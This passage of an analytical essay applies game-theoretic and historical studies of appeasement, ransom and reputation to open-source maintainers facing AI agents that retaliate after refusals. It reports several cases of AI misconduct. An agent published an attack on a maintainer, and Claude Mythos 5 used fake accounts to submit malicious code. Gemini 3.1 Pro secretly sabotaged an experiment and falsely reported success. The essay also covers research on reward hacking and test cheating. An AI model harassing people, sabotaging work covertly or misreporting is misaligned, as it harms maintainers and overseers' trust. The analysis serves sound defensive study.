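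If the power lets the first challenger go, it gets nothing from that challenger but keeps its full strength. The second challenger would now lose 4 by defying a strong power and nothing by defying a weak one, an average of 3.2. Handing over 3 is a smaller loss, so the second challenger does that. By yielding to the first challenger, the power ends up with 3 instead of 2.5.

In Treisman's model, a weak power can also concede to the first challenger, and the concession reveals nothing about its strength because a strong power would have conceded too. In Kreps and Wilson's game, one concession ruins a defender's reputation because only the ordinary type ever concedes. Appeasement can deter the second challenger in Treisman's model only if the power is already thought more likely than not to be strong, so it doesn't help a defender whom everyone already considers weak.

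Treisman illustrated the argument with two empires. Between 1895 and 1903, Britain gave way to the United States over the border of Venezuela, a canal in Central America and the border of Alaska. For part of that time, 300,000 British troops were fighting in South Africa. If every concession invited challenges, France would have been expected to press harder when British and French forces met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, three years after the Venezuelan dispute began. Instead, the British navy prepared for war and France backed down.

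Spain did the opposite. From 1618 its ministers treated every crisis as a test of the monarchy's reputation and fought on several fronts. A war in Italy helped cut funding for the Spanish forces in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621-25 to 29 million in 1626-30, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks. Treisman said that these cases illustrate his model and do not test it, and someone could choose two other empires to support the opposite lesson.

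Other defences of appeasement concern a single opponent. Treisman describes a 1996 model by the political scientist Robert Powell in which a declining state faces a challenger whose aims it doesn't know. The state should satisfy the challenger if its aims are limited, but fight as soon as possible, before growing weaker, if they are unlimited. Small concessions give the state time to find out which, but leave it in a worse position if the aims prove unlimited. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, an article on British policy in the 1930s, likewise describes appeasement as a strategy that may aim to avoid war only in the short term, and rejects the usual picture of it as a naive attempt to satisfy Hitler.

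Treisman's model only partly applies to a maintainer. His time and patience are limited, and agents could easily exhaust both. But in the model yielding saves resources, while in software it often doesn't, because somebody has to review, test and maintain whatever the project accepts. Closing a request takes a minute, and most of the effort of refusing goes into the quarrel that may follow. A maintainer who wants to save his strength can usually do so by refusing briefly and not arguing.

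Treisman's case for appeasement is stronger when refusing would do harm, as when an agent has found something truly damaging about the target and asks for something trivial. Powell's condition also applies here, since the target needs some reason to think the trivial thing is all the agent wants.

### What happened when governments and companies paid kidnappers

Kidnapping offers the most direct evidence, because kidnappers make explicit demands and some governments meet them while others refuse. Brazil is the classic example. In September 1969 guerrillas seized the American ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to get him back. Five months later they took the Japanese consul general, and the government complied again (Jenkins, 2018, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*). In June 1970 they took the German ambassador and got 40 prisoners released.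 In December they took the Swiss ambassador, and the government eventually released 70. In Argentina, companies paid ransoms for their executives, and more kidnappings and higher demands followed.

But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, which refused concessions. Many kidnappers there wanted publicity and made no demands, so they lost nothing under that policy. An agent instructed to blog frequently might resemble those kidnappers more than the ones in Brazil.

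Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested this effect statistically in three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, which officially refuse ransoms; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries with a record of paying, including France, Germany and Italy. Their model treats kidnappings as random events whose underlying rate can jump at dates estimated from the data, and it estimates how kidnappers' past successes affect that rate. From 2001 to 2013, successful negotiations by kidnappers encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the range was 26% to 57%.

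These are large effects, but the groups differed less in practice than in their stated policies. According to Jenkins' account of the data, from 2001 to 2013 kidnappers won concessions in about 24% of cases involving the ten paying countries and nearly 11% of those involving Americans. Some of the concessions for Americans probably came from other governments or private parties.

Two other studies that Jenkins reviews reached the opposite conclusion. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton (2015) found little sign that jihadist groups picked victims by nationality, and France, which the press often accuses of paying ransoms, saw no discernible rise in kidnappings. The think tank New America (2017) examined 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

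Counting victims by country is a weak test of the reputation argument, because there may be more Americans within reach of kidnappers. Brandt and colleagues tested it better by following each group over time, but other things also changed over that time. Al Qaeda's kidnappers became active in former French colonies in North Africa, where European victims were easier to find than American ones. In a model, that shift could look like an effect of European ransoms. Jenkins thought further analysis would have to reconcile the findings.

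After more than four decades of work on the subject, Jenkins thought the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping was stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it, though he admitted he was on "soft ground". Both can be true, because payment can attract kidnappers who want money, while refusal fails to deter those who have never heard of the policy, don't believe it or want something else. Kidnappers had some reason not to believe it, since the United States secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon. According to Jenkins, catching kidnappers and breaking up their gangs seems to reduce kidnapping most.

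Refusing demands also harms people. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. The groups' hatred of the United States explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. A reputation for firmness protects people who never learn that it did, while much of the harm falls on the hostage whose government refuses to pay. Similarly, though on a far smaller scale, a volunteer maintainer who refuses an agent's demands and is smeared for it bears much of the harm, while other maintainers face less pressure.

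### Bans on ransomware payments

Paying a ransom can help the victim but harm others, which is the main reason for banning ransom payments by law. Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. A hospital that can't open its patient records may be right to pay for its own patients' sake, but its payment funds the next attack and shows that hospitals pay. Each victim has a good reason to yield, though victims as a group would be better off if nobody did. A ban takes the choice away. If it works, attackers no longer have to guess whether a particular hospital will refuse, because they know that every hospital will.

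In January 2025 the British government proposed banning ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, including the health service, local councils and schools. Nearly three quarters of respondents to its consultation supported the ban, and in July 2025 the government said it would go ahead, though the plan still needed legislation. Other businesses could still pay but would have to tell the government first.

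The kidnapping evidence suggests two worries about a ban on ransom payments. Criminals who don't know about the ban, or who expect victims to pay in secret, will attack anyway, and some victims will suffer even though the ban didn't deter their attackers. Criminals who do know about it may turn to private companies that can still pay. This second worry assumes that attackers notice who pays, which the ban itself also assumes.

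### Governments and separatists

A government with many ethnic minorities is a closer analogy to a maintainer with many contributors than a kidnapping victim is, because it expects a series of demands and everyone can see its answers. Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, examined all separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a movement when the country had many ethnic groups and the land that others might claim was valuable. The chain-store argument predicts this, since a government with more future challengers has more to gain from looking tough.

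*Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (Walter, 2006) argued that ethnic groups decide whether to rebel partly by looking at whether the government has made concessions before. Walter's *Reputation and Civil War* added laboratory experiments with undergraduates and case studies of Indonesia and the Philippines, and interpreted Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh as signals to the country's other minorities. Those wars are a reminder that defending a reputation for firmness can do far more harm than making the concession.

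Other researchers could not reproduce the effect. Erika Forsberg (2013), for one, found that ethnic groups were no more likely to fight after others nearby had won concessions. Bormann and Savun thought both sides had failed to distinguish concessions made after armed conflict from those made in peacetime. They studied ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013 and found that other groups became more likely to start a war when a government granted territorial autonomy after an armed conflict, but not when it did so in peacetime. The effect was also limited to groups that already had a grievance because they had neither autonomy nor a share in the central government.

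They give India as an example. In the 1950s the government of Jawaharlal Nehru granted language-based states to largely peaceful movements and dealt only with leaders who renounced violence. Further peaceful demands followed, but organised armed conflict did not. In the late 1960s Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists to weaken her rivals, and violent movements spread in the northeast. In 1989 a rebel leader from the Bodo people explained his choice of violence by saying that the government "agrees to negotiate only with those groups that show their force".

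A government that concedes after a war may be weak in ways that would have invited the next rebellion anyway. Still, the pattern makes sense, and it is probably the most useful finding here for someone dealing with an agent. It suggests that observers learn which method won the concession, not just that the government is soft. If so, a maintainer can accept good code from agents that ask politely without teaching anyone that attacks work. The greater risk is rejecting every polite request and then giving in after an attack.

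### Do governments remember who backed down?

Some political scientists doubt that backing down damages a state's reputation. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders attribute an opponent's retreat to the circumstances of that crisis, so they do not expect another retreat next time. They are more likely to attribute an opponent's firmness to its character. If so, a state could earn a reputation for toughness but not for weakness, and backing down would be less dangerous than people fear.

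In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American leaders during the Cold War judged their opponents in crises. He found no evidence that they predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. They looked instead at its military power and how much it had at stake.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, replied that these critics had looked for the effects of reputation too late. Past conduct matters mainly because it changes what others believe about a state's interests. A leader who says that the British don't care much about some distant islands may have formed that opinion by watching them give up other colonies, even if he never mentions those colonies in a meeting. He has already formed that opinion by the time a crisis starts, so the effect of past conduct should show up earlier, in states' choices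 about whom to challenge.

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 fits this well. Its foreign minister had concluded from the Suez crisis of 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would make a deal over colonial questions rather than use force. Instead, Britain fought and retook the islands. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would have found no sign of his reasoning.

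Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo then tested the idea on disputes between states. Countries that had backed down were more likely to face a new challenge, and countries that had shown resolve were less likely to. The pattern held for observers as well as for the original opponent, and it continued after changes of leader. It was less clear that a reputation earned on one kind of issue carried over to another.

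Their reply is convincing on the main point, because the critics' method would miss cases where a reputation had deterred challengers before a crisis began. It doesn't support the old claim that every retreat anywhere invites attack everywhere. Treisman's model helps explain why: a retreat from a hard fight over something minor is weak evidence of how the defender would act in an easier fight over something important. A maintainer's concession is most likely to cause trouble when a later challenger would recognise its own situation in it, with similar code, a similar attack, and a maintainer who had refused until the attack came.

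## What changes when the agent has no stable memory or identity

When Argentina's foreign minister misjudged the Falklands, he had 26 years of British conduct to go on. An AI agent may remember nothing from the day before. A target's reputation for firmness can still matter to such an agent. Forgetting does much more damage to the agent's own reputation than to the target's.

### The target's reputation and the agent's reputation

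A target has a reputation for firmness when later challengers expect him to hold firm because he did so with earlier ones. This reputation can form even if the agent that attacked him remembers nothing, because another agent or its operator can read the old discussion on GitHub. An agent that researches its target, as MJ Rathbun researched Shambaugh, could discover that a maintainer had refused an earlier agent and kept refusing after it attacked him.

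A maintainer can reward an agent for good conduct or punish it for an attack only if he recognises the agent when it returns and his response changes what it does next. Neither condition is reliably met. Nobody can recognise an agent that returns under a new name, and an agent without a memory file can't connect a ban with the attack that led to it.

Firmness can still deter agents that remember nothing, as long as later agents look up what happened in earlier disputes. This gives a maintainer a reason to leave hostile discussions visible, because deleting them to keep the project tidy would also remove the evidence that he held out.

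### The chain-store game without a record

The chain-store game can show how much that evidence matters. In the version Kreps and Wilson analysed, each challenger sees everything that happened to the earlier ones. Suppose instead that each challenger sees none of this. The payoffs stay the same, and p is still the probability that the defender is the type who always resists.

An ordinary defender's answer to one challenger now has no effect on any other, so he yields every time, as he would in a single encounter. The challenger therefore expects resistance only if the defender is the stubborn type, which has probability p. It gains 0.5 if the defender yields and loses 0.5 if he resists, so the expected value of pressing is 0.5 × (1 - p) - 0.5 × p, or 0.5 - p. The challenger presses whenever p is below one half.

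With twenty challengers and p at one in a thousand, hiding the record makes the following difference.

| | Challengers see past encounters | Past encounters are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First challenger stays away if p is above | about 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| Challengers certain to stay away | 11 of 20 | None |
| Ordinary defender's expected total | 22 | 0 |
| Effect of resisting an early challenger | Keeps later ones in doubt | None |

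Without a record, the ordinary defender loses his whole gain. The stubborn type also does worse, because fighting off one challenger doesn't deter the next and he has to fight all twenty. For an agent that loses almost nothing when it fails, the threshold for p is close to 1, and without a record, adding future encounters would not lower it.

If p is above one half, every challenger stays away even from a defender with no record, so an ordinary defender gets protection he did nothing to earn. When challengers know nothing about a particular maintainer, p is their opinion of maintainers in general, which a language model probably gets from its training text and instructions. One volunteer can hardly change that opinion by holding out, though all of them would benefit if most did. Hospitals facing ransomware have the same problem.

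An agent that returns twenty times, saves nothing and looks nothing up is in the position of twenty strangers.

Real records lie between complete and hidden, and even a very short one can be enough to sustain a reputation. Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, considered challengers who see only the encounter just before their own. Suppose everyone expects an ordinary defender to yield every time, but he resists once. The next challenger concludes that he is the stubborn type and stays away. The challenger after that sees only that the previous one stayed away, which nobody would have done if they thought the defender was ordinary, so it stays away too, as does everyone after it. A patient defender would accept a loss of 1 for that, so always yielding can't be an equilibrium. Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, reached a related result for another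 family of games, in which a patient player can secure nearly the full value of a reputation however short the visible record is.

Sperisen also considered word of mouth, a less reliable record that fades over time. The next challenger hears of an encounter with some probability, the one after that with the square of that probability, and so on. If the probability is low enough, the ordinary defender goes back to yielding every time. With the payoffs used here, Sperisen's condition guarantees this when the probability is below 0.2, which means that an average of fewer than 0.25 later challengers hear of each encounter.

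A discussion on GitHub can stay up for years, but it deters only the agents that read it. If only one agent in ten looks, a public discussion deters little more than a hidden one would. Maintainers would probably reach more agents by stating in the project's instructions for contributors that they never reopen a request because of an attack.

### Cooperation among strangers

A target can deter challengers through its own record of responding to past challenges, even without knowing who they are. Getting challengers to behave well is harder if nobody can tell them apart, and economists have studied how well a community can enforce good behavior under that condition.

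The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If both defect, both get 0. Defecting always earns a player more points in that encounter, so self-interested players cooperate only if defecting would harm them later.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only his own experience. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, a set of Northwestern University slides, explains the mechanism. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defector defects against everybody from then on. The first defector gains 1, but his partner then defects against the next person he meets, who does the same to somebody else. The number of defectors roughly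 doubles each round at first, so in a community of 1,000 the defection reaches nearly everyone in about 13 rounds. It eventually comes back to the person who started it, and this prospect deters anyone who cares enough about the future, even though nobody would learn who the first defector was.

One weakness is that the first victim may not want to pass the punishment on. He knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating, and he may do better to accept his loss than to help start a collapse that will hurt him too. Kandori's punishment works only if a player loses enough by cooperating with a defector, and in a large community that loss has to be implausibly big. The other weakness is that a single mistake destroys cooperation for good.

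Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, dealt with both problems by making the punishment milder. After each round there is some chance of an amnesty that everyone can see, and everyone then cooperates again. Ellison set that chance so that the threat of punishment is just strong enough to deter a player from defecting first. Once others are defecting, one more defector makes less difference to how far defection spreads, so a victim no longer has a reason to keep cooperating. Because cooperation restarts after each amnesty, the community can also survive occasional accidental defections.

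This arrangement can't survive members who always defect. After an amnesty, somebody who defected by accident goes back to cooperating, but a permanent defector sets off the next collapse. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this research, includes a result by Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya. If each player has some small, independent chance of being a permanent defector, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous community fall close to zero, however patient the players are. An ordinary player who starts to defect looks like one more permanent defector, and in a community of thousands nobody can tell whether there are 50 of those or 51. The others therefore can't respond to his defection, so he loses almost nothing by it.

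Recognising faces isn't enough to sustain cooperation if the same two people rarely meet again. Each meeting reveals only whether one partner cooperated, so keeping track of thousands of people takes thousands of meetings, and any punishment is too far off to matter. Wolitzky found that gossip can restore cooperation, because people who exchange opinions about everyone they know learn far more at each meeting. In *Observations on Cooperation* (2017), Heller and Mohlin found that a few committed players disrupt the older mechanisms, but that cooperation could survive in various settings if players saw a few of their partner's past actions.

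Contagious punishment could easily happen among programmers. A maintainer who has spent an evening fighting off an agent may be short with the next newcomer, who may then be less patient with the next maintainer. This harms people but barely affects the agent, which doesn't suffer from the loss of goodwill if it has moved on to other work. An agent that keeps no memory can't even pass the punishment on, because the scheme requires each player to remember whether anyone has ever defected against him. And an agent that attacks after every refusal is the kind of permanent defector that ruins the scheme for everyone else.

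Kandori's second main result is more promising for software projects. A community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if each player carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. An account with a public history is such a label, but its owner can abandon it.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap pseudonyms

A cheap pseudonym is an account name that its owner can drop and replace with almost no effort or expense. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled how such names affect a community. Members meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. After each round, some members leave and the same number join. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can freely take a new name and then look exactly like a real newcomer.

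If names were permanent, players could easily sustain cooperation by trusting everybody, including newcomers, and defecting only against players who had misbehaved in the previous round. When players can change names freely, a player can defect, collect a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and return under a new name as a newcomer whom everyone trusts.

The community can prevent this by treating newcomers badly. In the arrangement Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", a newcomer who meets an established member cooperates, and the established member sometimes defects. When that happens, the newcomer gets -1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. A cheat gains only 1 by defecting. So if members tend to stay a long time, established members need to defect against newcomers only about half the time for the expected dues to cancel the gain from cheating and starting again.

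Honest newcomers get the same poor treatment as returning cheats, because nobody can tell them apart. Established members gain part of what the newcomers lose, but the rest benefits nobody. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the community loses about 5% of the value of full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does much better in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes. For instance, members could distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected, but in a large community somebody defects by mistake in almost every round. Under any arrangement, established members have to be enough better off than newcomers that nobody wants to start over under a new identity.

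In practice, the harm can be worse than a 5% loss. Friedman and Resnick cite an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies, whom a girl calling herself Kim had deceived for months. Some parents felt betrayed, and many stopped posting. The group then began to check that its members really were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. In software, this distrust would fall on beginners, for whom Shambaugh had reserved the task that MJ Rathbun took.

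Dues may not deter agents much either. They work only if they hurt a cheat at least as much as cheating helps him. A student may find it tedious to wait two weeks for a first review or to fix twenty spelling mistakes before anyone trusts him. A program that works day and night can do this on several accounts at once, and its operator pays only for the computing time.

Entry fees have a similar problem. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich players care about money a hundred times less than poor ones do, and members stay for ten rounds on average. Full cooperation is then worth about 10 to each member. The fee has to be more than 100 to stop a rich player from defecting for a gain of 1, and no poor player would pay that for something worth 10. If the fee is time and patience, agents are like the rich players because giving these up matters less to them.

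Friedman and Resnick's solution was an identifier that nobody can replace. An intermediary would give each person at most one per community and sign it without seeing it, much as someone can sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so people could stay anonymous. Members could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust them for it. Members with the special identifier could immediately trust newcomers who also had one, because a cheat could not get a second one for the same community.

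This would remove the need for dues, and in the model it restores nearly full cooperation. It requires an intermediary that can count people, each of whom has one legal identity. Agents are harder to count because an operator can start a thousand of them in an afternoon. The identifiers would have to belong to operators, unless someone could say what distinguishes one agent from another.

### How much a ban can take away

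Easily replaced pseudonyms also limit how severely anyone can punish an agent. As Wolitzky points out, an established player's prospects can never fall below a newcomer's, because he can always start over under a new name. The most an agent can lose from a ban is therefore the cost of a new account plus whatever standing the old one had built up.

Suppose an established account is worth 10 to an agent because maintainers review its code promptly. A new account is worth 7, and the agent loses 1 by setting one up. If the established account is banned, the agent loses 4 in total, 3 in standing and 1 in setting up a new account. The certainty of a ban would deter an attack that gains the agent 3, but not one that gains it 5. If the banned account is brand new, it has no standing to lose, so the agent loses only 1.

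The agent that tried to plant malicious code in July 2026 had opened its account for that purpose, so it had very little to lose. Its appeal against a suspension suggests that losing an account hindered it, but it had considered starting again under a new identity. MJ Rathbun had a blog and a history of contributions, which would have taken somewhat longer to replace.

A community can raise the limit by making accounts harder to get or by giving established ones more privileges. Either change makes things harder for honest newcomers.

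The calculation also assumes that the agent's choices depend on what it stands to lose. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that they don't. Nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, and in their view it has no concept of punishment and cannot learn from sanctions. They based their framework on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, so it is better evidence of what experts think than of how agents behave. The claim about learning is too strong. An agent could save a note that GitHub banned it after it published an attack, read the note the next day and act differently. Experiments would have to test whether agents do this. But Nguyen and colleagues are right that a ban can easily apply to something that will never know about it, although such a ban can still work as denial.

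### What counts as the same agent

MJ Rathbun looked like a single agent because it had one name, one blog and one set of accounts. But the underlying model kept changing, and the agent's SOUL.md file could change too, since it included the words "This file is yours to evolve." If the operator had copied that file to a new account and a new model, it would be hard to say whether the result was still MJ Rathbun.

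In the 1690s, John Locke tied personal identity to memory, with punishment in mind. He thought it would be as wrong to punish a waking man for thoughts he had in his sleep and was never conscious of as to punish one twin for what the other had done. By that standard, a session that starts without a memory file is not to blame for what the previous session did, nor is one copy of a model to blame for what another copy did.

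A maintainer is usually more concerned with the practical question of what the agent he is dealing with will do next. Another copy's conduct can be good evidence of this, even if this agent did nothing wrong. Its behavior depends on what carries over from the earlier encounter.

| What has changed | What usually carries over | Consequence for the target |
|---|---|---|
| New session, memory file kept | Model, instructions, account and saved notes | A reward or punishment can work if the agent saved a note of it |
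| New session, memory file lost | Model, instructions and account | The target knows the agent, but the agent doesn't know the target |
| New account | Model, instructions and saved notes | The agent may know the target, but the target doesn't know the agent |
| Edited instructions or notes | Model and account | The agent's past conduct is a weaker guide |
| New model | Instructions, account and saved notes | The agent may read about the episode and respond to it differently |
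| Another copy of the same model | Model, and perhaps instructions | The copies share no memories but tend to behave alike |

The target is worst off when the agent returns under a new account but keeps its memory file. The agent may have a note that this maintainer gave in last month, while the maintainer sees only a polite message from an account they don't recognize.

Agents can also start other agents to do parts of a task. Nguyen and colleagues note that those agents can start more agents, so the chain of responsibility keeps changing. A maintainer who bans the account that posted an attack may be banning a helper agent that has already finished its work.

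If an agent attacks a maintainer, other agents that run on the same model with similar instructions are more likely to do it too, whereas an attack by one human contributor reveals little about the next. But they won't all do so. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, only about one in five Mythos 5 runs affected real people or organisations.

When attacks are rare, one attack is much stronger evidence about an agent's other copies than one peacefully accepted refusal is. Suppose a maintainer thinks that agents based on a certain model attack after either 1% or 20% of refusals, and considers the two rates equally likely. He would expect an attack after 10.5% of refusals. If the first agent he refuses attacks him, the higher rate becomes twenty times as likely as the lower one, and his estimate for the next copy should rise to about 19%. If the first agent accepts the refusal peacefully,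 his estimate should fall only to about 9.5%, because most agents would accept it at either rate.

Because of this similarity, a fault in a popular model could also turn thousands of agents into defectors on the same day. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result therefore doesn't carry over directly to copies, because it assumes that each player's chance of being a permanent defector is independent of everyone else's.

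The similarity between copies of an agent also complicates the case against appeasement. If one copy comes up with a tactic, another in the same situation probably will too, even if it has no information about the first. So when a maintainer gives in to one agent and a second attacks him a week later, the concession may not have invited the second attack. Testing whether it did would require comparing him with maintainers who refused similar agents.

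A target also can't easily tell which agents are copies of each other. An account name doesn't reveal the model behind it, and two agents on the same model may behave quite differently if only one has the instruction "Don't stand down". Shambaugh could not have told from the GitHub account which company's model had written the attack on him.

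## How a concession could change what agents do later

A concession can lead to more pressure only if something carries its effect to a later decision. In people, memory does this. For an AI agent, the carrier could be the text of the current session, a file the agent saves, the operator, the public record on GitHub, or the training of a later model. A session's text affects one agent for a few hours or days, while training could affect every copy of a model.

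### Later in the same session

Within a session, an agent can learn from a concession immediately, because the maintainer's reply becomes part of its running record. For this to cause more pressure, the agent must still have an unmet goal after the maintainer gives in. The concession must also be included in the summary that replaces the record at each compaction. MJ Rathbun published its attack eight hours into a 59-hour run. If matplotlib had merged the agent's code that day, the agent would have had up to two more days to try the same tactic on other projects.

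Replays of the July incident show how much an agent's record affects what it does next. Järviniemi and colleagues took Claude Mythos 5's record from just before it submitted the malicious code, compacted it into a summary and made up to 16 edits. The edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. The model then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the result of every command, so nothing reached the internet.

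After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 edits, it still kept attacking in every replay. The researchers then added a section to the summary that said DO NOT ATTACK, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays.

One direct instruction changed the agent's conduct far more than 16 edits from which it could have inferred the same thing. A summary containing the words "pressure works, keep going" may be more dangerous than one that records only that a maintainer merged the code after a hostile post. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers varied what the agent knew about the maintainer, not how he replied.

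Anthropic also replayed the incident, and its results suggest that timing matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays that started early in the run. That fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to a kind of "momentum".

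Anthropic's early edits probably worked better than AISI's for one of two reasons. AISI may have stepped in too late, since its replays started when the agent had already settled on a plan and was about to submit the code. Or the difference may be that Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning, while AISI changed the facts in a summary, and a model may be less likely to ignore a worry that appears to be its own.

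If momentum is real, a maintainer's early replies matter more than later ones, and a small concession in the middle of an attack is unlikely to end it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the July agent kept attacking until it reached its limit on how much text it could process. If so, that limit stopped the agent, not AISI's shutdown of its test runs on 28 July.

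### Through the memory file

A concession can affect later sessions through a memory file, but only if the agent writes a note that connects the concession with the pressure. The agent then has to read that note in a later session and face a similar situation.

Language models can resume an old dispute after reading about it in written records. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project. The session began with very little history, so the model read the team's messages. It found that it had twice objected to an experiment on welfare grounds, and that the project lead had overruled it and restricted where it could post. The experiment was due to run that night.

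Gemini had never made these objections, which were part of the invented scenario, but it acted on them. It reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. Instead, it planted a file that made the experiment run normally but do nothing, and reported that all had gone well. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario and hid it in 11. Of the other eleven models, one interfered secretly in one of 20 runs, and the rest never did.

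These rates are not typical, because the researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce this kind of behaviour. The case also involved a refusal, not a concession. Still, if a model can act on a grievance found only in old messages, it could presumably act on a note that an attack succeeded. The case shows a risk of firmness too, because an agent that expects open resistance to fail may switch to a tactic the target can't see.

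MJ Rathbun listed its lessons from the matplotlib dispute, including "Fight back", in a public blog post. Outsiders don't know whether it also copied them into a file that it read again later. But "Fight back" is an instruction, and the July replays suggest that instructions have more effect than facts. A maintainer can't edit an agent's notes but can give it a short statement to save, such as "This project never reopens a request because of an attack", which is easier to carry into the next session than three paragraphs of argument.

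### Through the operator

An operator can remember a concession after it is gone from the agent's memory. The operator has to notice the concession, connect it with what the agent did, and want more concessions. The operator can then tell the agent to be more aggressive or start more agents like it.

An operator could also spread a pressure tactic without knowing about it. Suppose he gives several agents different instructions, counts how many changes each agent gets merged, and keeps the most successful instructions. If one agent does best because maintainers give in to its attacks, he will copy its instructions to the others, even if neither he nor the agent has learned that attacks work. This requires several agents, a running count, and enough concessions to affect the count.

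There is little evidence about operators. MJ Rathbun's operator said they gave it very little guidance, and nothing they published suggests that they compared instructions in this way. AISI, the operator in July, learned to be more careful. According to Bot Mutiny, it has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. But it learned this from its own monitoring and records, which a less careful operator might never have checked.

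### Through the public record

Other agents can learn from a concession if they look for earlier disputes, find the right one and see that it resembles their own. The July incident is evidence for the first two steps, since later agents found and used messages an earlier agent had left. TechSpot reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also broke into a GitHub account that another AI agent had created.

Those agents had an unusually easy job because they were working on the same challenge and the messages were meant for them. An agent reading an old discussion would find it much harder to work out that a maintainer merged code because of a hostile blog post. MJ Rathbun researched Shambaugh's history to find material for an attack, but it did so after he had refused. Neither agent is known to have chosen a target because that person had given in before.

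People who run agents can read the same discussions, and they may be better than the agents at recognizing when someone has given in. Public text can also reach agents that never search for it, because companies train language models on large amounts of public text.

### Through training

Companies also train models by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose one task is to get code accepted by a simulated maintainer, who gives in when the model harasses him. If the grader checks only whether he merged the code, training rewards harassment.

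Training would reinforce pressure only if the model sometimes tried it, it worked, and the grader did not penalise it. A real maintainer's concession would affect training only if a company trained on records of real use. One such record would make very little difference, whereas a simulated maintainer could give in thousands of times during training. Firmness may therefore matter most among the people who design the training tasks.

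Teaching a model good rules beforehand may not prevent this. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution that included rules to avoid harm and never game an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking those rules.

In one experiment, researchers rewrote harmful requests as maths problems and rewarded models for answering them. The original model, without the constitution, gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of these requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The models trained on the constitution reached 60% in the same time and had caught up by 120 steps. When the researchers kept rewarding the constitution on some of the other prompts, the figure at 120 steps was still 65%.

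In another experiment, models could earn rewards during training by cheating on programming tasks. The original model's cheating rose from 3% to 38% on a separate set of tasks with contradictory tests, which a model can pass only by cheating or by writing code for the particular test. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, but they still cheated less than the original on short written tasks unlike those in the training.

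The constitution did change how the models reasoned. When the models trained on it gave harmful answers to the maths problems, they first argued 92% of the time that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. An agent that had learned to harass maintainers might similarly argue that it was only holding a gatekeeper to account.

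Both experiments used the same small model, and neither involved pressure on a person. The researchers also rewarded the bad behaviour directly and repeatedly. The effect was fairly narrow. After the training on maths problems, harmful answers rose somewhat when requests were disguised as code, but hardly at all when they came as a story or in plain words. This was partly deliberate, because the training penalised harmful answers to plain requests. A company that penalised harassment in some tasks and overlooked it in others might get a similarly uneven result.

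Training can also teach a model to look for whatever its grader wants. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader wanted and what users or developers wanted. Each copy's documents gave these parties different preferences. How the copies' behavior then differed showed which party the model was following.

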